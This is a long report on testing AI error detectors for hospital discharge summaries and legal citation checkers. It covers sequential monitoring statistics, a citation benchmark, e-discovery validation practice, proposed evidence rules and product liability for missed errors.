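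An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff look at it. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, built one for question-answering systems whose operators keep changing the model. It works like a gambler's account. The gambler starts with one unit and bets, on each checked output, that the error rate is above an agreed limit:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × [1 + λ(Mₜ − b)]

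Eₜ is the gambler's wealth after output t. Mₜ is 1 if output t contains an error and 0 otherwise, b is the limit, and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler can change the bet over time, but must set it between 0 and 1/b before seeing the next result.

If the true error rate is at or below the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible. If the alarm is raised when wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

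Suppose the hospital sets the limit at 2% of unflagged lines and uses λ = 1. Each wrong line then multiplies the wealth by 1.98, and each correct line multiplies it by 0.98. If ten of the first 200 audited lines are wrong, the wealth reaches 19.9, just below the alarm threshold. An eleventh error would trigger the alarm. A single test of 200 lines, planned in advance, could raise the alarm at eight errors, so a test that can be checked at any time is less sensitive at any one check.

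If the share of wrong unflagged lines rose to 4%, the alarm would go off after about 380 audited lines, or two weeks. In that time, about 200 more wrong lines would go out unflagged than if the rate had stayed at 1.1%. Smaller increases take much longer to detect. At a true rate of 3%, the alarm would take more than 3,000 lines with the same bet, or about 1,350 with half the bet.

The 3% case matters because a useless detector would produce it. If the generator gets 3% of lines wrong and the flags are random, about 3% of unflagged lines will be wrong. The audit could take seven weeks to reveal this even with the smaller bet, but the nightly rerun of stored drafts would reveal a software fault by the next morning.

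A long period of good results can also delay the alarm. With the fixed bet, 1,000 audited lines at a 1.1% error rate would leave the gambler with about four millionths of a unit. If the rate then rose to 4%, the alarm would take about 1,950 lines instead of 380. The hospital can avoid most of this delay by betting little or nothing while recent results are good and more when errors increase. Dubey and Huo use a similar adaptive bet, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

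Their main contribution is a way to continue the test when the system changes. The limit b is estimated from labelled data, so each new version needs a new estimate. The operator must choose the new version before collecting the fresh labelled data used to set its limit. Each estimate also uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. If 100 updates each had an independent 5% chance of error in the estimate, the chance of at least one error would be 99.4%. Splitting the 5% across all 100 keeps the chance of any error at or below 5%. The gambler's wealth carries over from one version to the next, so an update can't erase the evidence already collected.

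A hospital that sets its limit by policy, such as 2% for every version, doesn't need those estimates. It can keep the same limit and account through every update, but it would still need fresh labelled drafts to choose the new version's threshold.

Dubey and Huo tested their method on multiple-choice questions with Qwen2.5 models and a 5% limit on false alarms. It raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and raised none in the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. When they switched to a weaker model, the miss rate was 8.9% if they set the threshold on fresh data, below the 10% target, but 15.4% if they reused the old model's data.

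Those results don't show that a hospital would get its alarm in time. The simulation had the right answer to every question, but a hospital would know the right answer only for the lines its pharmacists audit. At 200 lines a week, they would need almost six months to check 5,000. The method's formal guarantee also applies only to systems that choose from a fixed list of answers, so it excludes open-ended text. But the betting test needs only a yes-or-no label for each audited line, so it can be used for medication errors if the hospital samples lines at random. Auditing at most one line per summary would keep a single unusual record from triggering the alarm with several errors in a row.

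## What would courts and law firms need?

A law firm would need evidence that a detector catches errors in the firm's own briefs that a database lookup misses. Legal software has no general equivalent of medical device authorisation, so a vendor can sell a citation checker that nobody outside the company has tested. The firm would therefore have to collect most of the evidence itself.

### Who decides whether a tool is good enough?

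The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps judges research and interpret facts or law as high-risk, so the provider must assess it itself before putting it on the market. The category doesn't cover a law firm's own drafting tools. The Act as adopted set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help recover small debts. The authorisation covers the firm, not its software, but the regulator did consider the risk of fabricated citations, and Garfield's system cannot propose case law.

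Otherwise, the decision falls to the lawyer who signs the brief, the firm that buys the tool, the judge who reads the filing, and the insurer that covers the firm. The lawyer remains responsible for every citation, even if software has checked it. An insurer can ask about a firm's AI checks before renewing the firm's policy.

On 24 November, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to study AI in the courts and develop safeguards, though its listed duties do not include approving products. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes a UK report that makes recommendations on using AI to prepare court documents, including witness statements and expert evidence.

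### A benchmark for citation checkers

The best public evidence on citation checking comes from Liu and colleagues, who have counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a number that grows every year. Newer models have not solved the problem. The share of bad citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, including more lesser-known cases, which take longer to check.

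The benchmark has 1,300 short excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

They scored the checkers on 390 of the excerpts. In the main system, GPT-5 keeps a list of every citation, quotation and holding (what the court decided) and marks each as correct, wrong or pending. It then chooses its next step, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or searching within an opinion. It can take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

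The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same system and with Claude Code, a commercial agent, running Opus 4.8. The first six rows give recall, lawyers' usual word for sensitivity.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
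| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 27.0% | 68.8% |

Search made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors.

The perfect scores for invented cases came from an easy test. Liu and colleagues made up the names of the reporters (published series of court decisions) in those citations, but an invented case in a real filing may cite a genuine reporter. They also left every citation missing from CourtListener unaltered, so the planted errors include no real Westlaw-only citation turned into a fake one. Such errors would be much harder to catch because a free database lacks many of the real Westlaw numbers as well as the fake ones.

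### What the false alarms would cost

F1 depends on both precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0%. This is far below its recall of 84.4% because it raises many false alarms. The recall percentages fit a test set of 314 errors, of which GPT-5 caught 265. To catch that many at 40.8% precision, it must have raised about 650 flags, of which about 385 were false.

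A real brief would have fewer errors than the test excerpts, so an even smaller share of the flags would be right. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and six are wrong, with the same mix of error types as the test. If the checkers raise false alarms at roughly the same rate per correct citation, the results would look like this:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 5 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 2 |
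| False alarms | 35 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 40% |

At five minutes per flag, a lawyer would spend more than three hours on GPT-5's flags and about 50 minutes on Claude Code's. The extra time could be worthwhile for a lawyer about to file an important brief. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings would probably prefer Claude Code.

Some of the false alarms come from gaps in the free database. The test set contains 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. A court that treated "not found" as "fabricated" would therefore wrongly accuse some lawyers. Before acting on a flag, a clerk should check a commercial database or ask the lawyer for a copy of the opinion.

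Closed databases also explain much of the trouble with pincites. US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but the official page numbers often come from commercial publishers. Of the opinions the checkers retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues, so people without lawyers are the least able to check what a chatbot wrote for them. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, so a Canadian court can reasonably expect everyone to look up their citations. A US court that wanted the same might have to provide the search tool.

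Searching also takes many steps. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation, so a brief with 100 citations would need about 440. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, which caused 37% of its misses. It used up some of its steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in about 40% of excerpts. A higher limit or better planning might raise its recall.

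### Where would a probe help?

None of these checkers uses activations. For invented cases and wrong case names, lookup is better than a probe. Two of the three checkers in the table caught every planted error of both kinds, whereas Naboulsi's citation probe had an AUROC of 0.886. A lookup also gives the lawyer the actual case to read. Lookup works for pincites and quotations too, because software that has the right page can compare the text word for word.

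Detecting misstated holdings is a more promising use, because a simple lookup can't catch them. An observer model could process the opinion together with the sentence that cites it, and a probe on the model's activations could score how well they match. Rathmayr and colleagues built this kind of detector for other documents, but they did not test it on legal opinions, many of which would exceed their software's input limit. The probe would also have to improve on using GPT-5 alone, which caught 83.2% of misstated holdings by reading the opinions. Santra and colleagues tested a detector on court cases, but their results offer little evidence here because it judged one-word predictions such as "Violation", not descriptions of what a court held.

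A firm could also use a probe to choose which opinions to read first. Suppose a brief cites 100 opinions and misstates six of the holdings, and the firm has time to read 40 opinions. Reading 40 at random would find 2.4 errors on average. A probe that catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of correct citations would flag about 14. Reading those first and choosing the other 26 at random would find about 4.8, twice as many. This assumes that a probe can do as well on holdings as the best probes do on long factual answers, which nobody has shown.

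A probe trained on labels like those of Obeso and colleagues could flag real but obscure decisions. Database lookups tend to miss these decisions too, so the probe may be unreliable for checking cases that a lookup can't find.

### How lawyers validate document review

Litigators already have a method for estimating what software missed. In US lawsuits, each side must search its files and hand over relevant documents. With technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label a small set of documents, and software uses those labels to predict which of the rest are relevant.

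According to Bauer (2018), courts used to presume that human review was accurate unless the other side could show a deficiency. The growing use of technology-assisted review (TAR) led to more emphasis on statistical checks. People miss documents too, so the difference in treatment is hard to justify, but it produced a useful set of tests.

The best-known test is the elusion test. Lawyers read a random sample of the documents that a search or review left out, called the null set, and count the relevant ones. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. For a citation detector, the null set would be the unflagged citations, and the elusion rate would be the residual error rate.

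Suppose a company searches 100,000 documents, hands over 10,000, of which 9,000 are relevant, and discards 90,000. Its lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. That implies about 900 missed documents in the whole discard pile, so

recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 900) = 91%

With only 15 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 86% to 95%.

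The elusion rate alone can mislead. If the company had handed over only 100 relevant documents and still missed 900, the elusion rate would again be 1%, but recall would be 10%. A citation vendor could mislead in the same way by reporting that only 1% of unflagged citations are wrong. If 1% of all citations were wrong to begin with, the unflagged ones are no more reliable than the full set.

An elusion sample also misses mistakes that people make after the software has run. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends sampling the null set, the documents that reviewers marked as relevant and those they marked as not relevant. A law firm should likewise sample the flags that its lawyers dismissed. If an associate dismisses a correct flag, the bad citation ends up in the brief, and a sample of unflagged citations would not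 reveal it.

### What courts have accepted and disputed

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first judicial opinion to approve computer-assisted review, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026). The court told lawyers that they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig".

The most detailed protocol is the January 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), a price-fixing case in Illinois. It calls for a validation sample from all three groups that ACEDS later recommended sampling. When a party uses TAR, the sample has 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked not relevant and 2,000 that the software excluded. An expert reads all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Under the order, recall of around 70–80% is consistent with an adequate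 review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. The parties must try to resolve disagreements over recall and validation before taking them to the special master, a court-appointed expert.

Parties often resist disclosing training and validation documents. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) cite a legal primer that calls this disclosure one of the most contentious issues in technology-assisted review (TAR).

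The parties disputed the elusion test in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.*, another Illinois case from 2018. They had agreed to use keyword searches but disagreed about what should happen afterwards. The defendants proposed discussing extra search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, and the judge sided with them. Sampling was the better answer, because a party that hasn't seen the discarded documents has little way of knowing what is missing.

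Courts can apply similar checks to people's decisions. In a 2025 case over sexual assault claims, a California federal court let Uber review samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and see which items their lawyers had marked as relevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

In the newest decision, *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, the court required less. Subscribers had challenged LinkedIn's use of Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to review documents. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the magistrate judge treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and applied the usual standards of reasonableness and proportionality. The court would not dictate how LinkedIn used the tool without a specific showing of a problem. DLA Piper (2026) concludes that parties need not disclose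 detailed performance figures without such a showing, but advises that elusion, precision and recall remain important parts of a defensible review.

Some evidence supports the court's relaxed view of the tool in *Schulte*. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared the same product with human reviewers. The product found 89% of the documents that the reviewers had marked as relevant, and 85% of the documents it selected were ones they had marked as relevant. But the opposing party has trouble showing a specific deficiency if it never sees the error rates, so *Schulte* could leave poor reviews unchallenged.

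These decisions support using sampling to validate a citation detector, but a firm shouldn't adopt their tolerance for misses. Discovery requires a reasonable search, and both sides expect it to miss some documents. A brief with 100 citations and six errors would still contain one or two bad citations after a check with 80% recall, and one invented case is enough to bring sanctions. However, opponents and judges can look up every citation in a brief, whereas they can't read the documents that a company excluded from discovery.

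### When a detector's output becomes evidence

A court would rarely need a detector's score to decide whether a citation is fake, because the judge can look up the case. Scores are more likely to matter in disputes about facts, such as a lawsuit over a wrong dose in a discharge summary in which the patient's expert testifies that an available detector would have flagged the error.

In US federal courts, that testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, it:

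- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said that judges may consider whether anyone has tested a method and its known or potential error rate. A good validation study supplies both. The expert would also need to run the same version of the detector on the original draft, because a different version could give a different score.

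A flag alone would be weak evidence that a line is wrong, since most flags are false alarms when errors are rare.

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, but it is less clear what applies when no expert testifies. For example, a hospital's IT technician might print the detector's log and offer it as proof that a summary was accurate. The technician could confirm that the log is genuine without knowing whether the detector works.

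Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the first version, which would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft these rules, voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Public comments closed in February 2026.

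Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether a rule was needed. Some saw no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether to require an expert every time.

The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. According to the draft's explanatory note, convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate could count as this other proof.

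The note also suggests what a judge should examine:

- whether the training data represent the people in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and have access to it;
- whether the other side knows enough about how it works.

A linear probe would do fairly well on some of these points. Its maker can disclose the formula, training labels and test results, and anyone with the same model and input can reproduce the score. Explaining why particular activations indicate an error is much harder. The note proposes that courts exclude most unexplainable AI output, but let a party overcome the problem by calling an expert who describes the training and shows a low error rate. A detector that misses 30% of errors would have trouble meeting the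 error-rate requirement.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

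For now, a party offering a log without an expert might rely on Rule 901(b)(9), which allows a system's output to be authenticated by showing that the system produces an accurate result. Authentication requires less proof than reliability does under Rule 702. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that Rule 901(b)(9) mixes authentication with reliability. An opponent could still argue that the log is expert opinion and should meet the higher standard.

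Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

### A law firm's acceptance file

Before relying on a detector, a firm should put together a file that a sceptical partner, insurer or judge could follow. No court requires such a file. The proposal below draws on the citation benchmark, document review practice and the draft note to Rule 707.

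| Item | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| Scope | The filings and error types the tool covers, and the errors that lawyers must look for themselves |
| Comparison with lookup | Errors caught by lookup alone and by lookup plus the detector, on the same briefs |
| Local test | Recall for each error type and false alarms per brief, using labels from lawyers who did not see the flags |
| Databases | Where the tool searches, and whether it distinguishes "does not exist" from "could not check" |
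| Audits | Errors found in random samples of unflagged citations and dismissed flags |
| Records for each filing | Model and tool versions, threshold, search results and the lawyer's decision on every flag |
| Independent tests | Results from people unconnected with the vendor, and any contract terms that restrict such tests |
| Responsibility | Who reads the cited passages before filing, and who can withdraw the tool |

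The firm should first compare the detector with lookup. If the detector catches nothing that lookup misses, the firm has no reason to buy it or run the other tests.

Labeling 1,000 citations for the local test would take one lawyer almost 170 hours at ten minutes per citation. At a 6% error rate, those citations would contain about 60 errors, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about ten percentage points. Sixty errors are too few to measure recall for each of the five error types, so the firm could plant extra wrong pincites and misstated holdings in old briefs and report the results for the planted errors separately.

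Few small firms could spare that much time. They could start by comparing tools on the public benchmark, although a vendor may have trained its product on it. They should also look up every citation and have a lawyer read the cited passage, using any detector only to choose which passages to read first.

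## Who is liable when a detector misses an error?

The professional who signed the document is the most likely to be held liable. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for fabricated citations regardless of what software they used to check them, and a physician remains responsible for a discharge summary they signed. A hospital can also be liable for choosing a poor detector or failing to maintain it. Patients in the United States have had trouble suing software makers, but a new EU directive should make such claims easier in the EU. No court appears to have ruled on an error that a narrow error detector missed, so the answer for medical use depends on analogies with other products.

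### One wrong dose

Suppose a patient's record lists 2.5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, once a day. The AI-drafted discharge summary lists 5 mg, the detector does not flag the line, and the physician signs. The patient's family doctor renews the prescription at 5 mg, and the patient has a serious bleed. As on the earlier sample label, the detector catches 75% of wrong doses.

**The clinician.** Under US state law, a patient who sues a clinician must prove that the clinician owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury that led to real losses. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists similar elements for Europe: harm, a clear causal link and fault. The standard of care is the skill and care that clinicians in the same field ordinarily use in similar circumstances, and expert witnesses usually explain it to the jury.

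A physician who compared every line with the record and still overlooked an error has a fair defence, because careful people miss some errors. The defence is weak if the physician skipped the warfarin line because it had no flag, and the label would weaken it further by showing that the physician knew, or should have known, that the detector misses a quarter of wrong doses. Evidence about how often people miss errors would help the physician more than evidence about the detector. If a study found that pharmacists who read every line still miss 20% of wrong doses, a jury could see that one miss does not prove carelessness.

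Courts could eventually find hospitals negligent for not using a detector. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable because its tugs lacked radio receivers that would have warned of a storm, even though few owners had them. Courts give more weight to common practice in medicine than in shipping, so the same argument against a hospital would be premature while few hospitals use detectors.

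A hospital is liable for negligence by its employees, who usually include its pharmacists. It can also be liable for its own negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals must maintain safe equipment, select competent physicians, oversee the people who practise there and enforce adequate policies. The details differ between states.

The patient could argue that the hospital bought the detector without testing it on its own drafts, kept an old threshold after a generator update, or let pharmacists skip unflagged lines without auditing them. Lawyers would call these negligent selection, maintenance and supervision. A silent run followed by regular audits would be a good defense against all three claims, but if the silent run had bad results and managers ignored them, the hospital could lose the case.

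The patient must also show that the hospital's failure caused the harm. Suppose the outdated threshold had cut the detector's sensitivity to wrong doses from 75% to 40%. Of 100 wrong doses, the neglected detector would miss 60 and a maintained one would miss 25. If the maintained detector catches everything the neglected one does, it would have caught 35 of those 60 misses, or 58%. That is just enough to show that proper maintenance would more likely than not have produced a flag. If sensitivity had fallen only to 55%, the maintained detector would have caught 20 of 45 misses, or 44%, and the claim would probably fail in a state that requires more than an even chance.

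A saved draft is better evidence than these averages because an expert can run the maintained version of the detector on it and see whether it flags the warfarin line. If the hospital keeps no drafts, both sides have only the averages to argue from.

Hospital managers may fear that audits create evidence for patients' lawyers. State peer review laws and the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keep some safety work confidential, although courts disagree about how much. A hospital that skips audits to avoid creating such evidence has no proof that it supervised the detector.

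**The detector's maker.** US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. One is a manufacturing defect, a departure from the intended design for which the maker is liable even if it took every care. If a vendor accidentally ran a probe at the wrong numerical precision, as Rathmayr and colleagues did during development, that might qualify.

For a design defect, many states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The patient could propose a lower threshold, or a fixed rule that sends every blood thinner to a pharmacist. The maker's own threshold tests would show that a lower threshold was possible but would have produced more flags. In the earlier hospital example, raising sensitivity from 45% to 70% increased daily flags from 26 to 71. The fixed rule is harder for the maker to argue against, since it adds few flags and covers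 a drug well known to be dangerous.

The third kind is an inadequate warning. A label that gives the detector's sensitivity for each error type is a good defence, while a single flattering accuracy figure, like the one Workado advertised, would help the patient's case. The patient still has to show that a better warning would have changed what the hospital or physician did.

**The generator's maker.** The generator wrote the wrong dose, but its maker may be the hardest defendant to hold liable. Under a common US rule, the supplier of a sound component is not liable for the finished product unless it substantially helped integrate the component and that integration caused the defect. OpenAI supplied a general-purpose model, and Epic built the drafting tool around it, so the patient would have a more direct claim against Epic. To hold OpenAI liable, the patient would have to show that the model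 was defective or that OpenAI failed to warn of a danger it knew about.

The detector's validation study would also be useful here, because it measures how often the generator gets medication lines wrong. An undisclosed update that doubled the rate of wrong doses would strengthen a claim against the company that made the update. Tests that traced the errors to Epic's prompt or to a faulty records feed would weaken a claim against OpenAI.

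*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported in 2020 that courts in the UK and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Does FDA authorisation protect the maker?

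Federal law bars states from adding to the federal safety requirements for a medical device or imposing different ones. A jury's verdict can count as such a requirement, because the jury has decided that the maker's design or label was not good enough. When federal law blocks a claim in this way, lawyers say it pre-empts the claim.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the device premarket approval, its most demanding review, and the Supreme Court held that federal law pre-empted the patient's claims about the catheter's design and labelling. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. But *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) bars claims based solely on a company deceiving the FDA.

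*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), by contrast, let a patient's claims over a pacemaker go ahead, because the device's 510(k) clearance was not a federal judgement that its design was safe. That clearance depends on equivalence to an older device. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

*Lohr* suggests that a detector with 510(k) clearance would get little protection. Protection under the De Novo route is less certain. The FDA examines safety on that route and can set special controls, but the Supreme Court has not decided how pre-emption applies. If a special control dictated the wording of a warning, the maker could argue that a jury may not require different wording. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about tampon warnings in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997).

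If software that corrects doses and sends summaries without review won premarket approval, *Riegel* would protect its maker, even though patients depend most on the software when nobody checks its output. A patient could still sue the hospital and its staff, whom pre-emption does not protect.

This law does not protect software outside the FDA's device rules, and neither an ISO certificate nor a statistical certificate pre-empts liability claims. Either certificate can still serve as evidence that the maker was careful.

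### Is software a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and American courts have traditionally counted only physical objects as products. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for scoring defendants' risk before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. That precedent is unfavorable to patients who sue over a missed error, because a probe also produces a score that a professional then uses.

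Other courts have allowed claims over software design to proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), an appeals court revived a claim that the design of a hospital's ordering software had misled clinicians about the monitoring they had ordered. If a court decides that a detector is not a product, the patient can still sue its maker for negligence but has to prove that the maker was careless.

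The maker may also rely on the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or device satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician, who then decides what is right for the patient. Whether the rule covers hospital software is unsettled. It suits a detector that highlights lines for a pharmacist who reads them all, but it is a much poorer fit for one that lets the pharmacist skip lines, because no professional exercises judgement about the skipped lines.

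The warning also has to reach the right person. If the maker gave the sensitivity figures to the hospital's purchasing office but the pharmacist saw only an unmarked line on the screen, the patient could reasonably argue that the intermediary was never warned.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU updated its 1985 rules on defective products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules.

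An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its labelling, its foreseeable uses and the products it works with. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. A medication detector, like a smoke alarm, has that purpose. One missed dosing error would not by itself prove a defect, because the court weighs all the circumstances, but it would count against the maker in a way that US law does not clearly provide for.

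The directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant material once a patient has made a plausible case. This could include the validation protocol, the results at other thresholds and the log of complaints. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.

A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
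- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove a defect or its effect, even after disclosure. The patient then need only show that the defect or effect is likely. A probe with thousands of weights could well create this difficulty. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, most obviously with a sound validation study, and would have little evidence to offer without one.

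*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains for small software firms in Austria that faulty updates and missing security updates can also create liability while the maker controls the software. A detector's maker that releases a badly refitted probe could therefore be liable for a defect that did not exist when the detector was sold.

The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. A hospital that develops a detector for its own use, for example by training its own probe, can count as the manufacturer. Otherwise, claims against hospitals and clinicians mostly remain under national law, which usually requires patients to prove fault.

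Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and not all will be ready. In Germany, the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from that date, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria acts, its courts would have to apply the existing law, reading it in line with the directive as far as they can.

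In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are now split over whether to bring such rules back.

### What mock jurors think

Few malpractice cases reach a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In the best-known experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates. The table gives approximate results for a missed brain bleed.

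| What participants learned | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | 34% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, and how often its flags are wrong | 49% |

The second and third rows are closest to the warfarin case, because in both the software and the professional missed the same error. Telling participants the error rate helped the radiologist, perhaps because a miss by a generally reliable system suggests the abnormality was hard to see. In a second scenario, a missed lung cancer, the error rates made less difference.

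The rate in the third row appears on a detector's label as the residual error rate. On the sample label it is 1.1%, which is low partly because only 3% of lines were wrong to begin with. The patient's lawyer would tell the jury that the same detector misses 25% of wrong doses. Both figures are correct, and nobody has tested how jurors respond to hearing both. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the research, told AJMC (2026) that simple figures such as false positive rates can strongly influence juries.

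A second experiment by the same group varied when the radiologist read the scan. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist disagreed. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (53%) did, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

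A hospital could copy this by having pharmacists read the medication list before the flags appear. This would take more time, and the experiment did not test whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the error. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if disagreeing with AI is legally risky, radiologists will order follow-up tests that patients don't need. Pharmacists might similarly change correct doses to match a false flag.

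An earlier study of 2,000 US adults also found that following AI advice may carry less legal risk than doctors assume, even when the treatment is unusual (reported in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*). All of these studies used short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

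### A fabricated citation that passes the checker

A citation checker may pass an invented case that a lawyer then cites in a filed brief. In US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Courts read this to require lawyers to look at the cases they cite.

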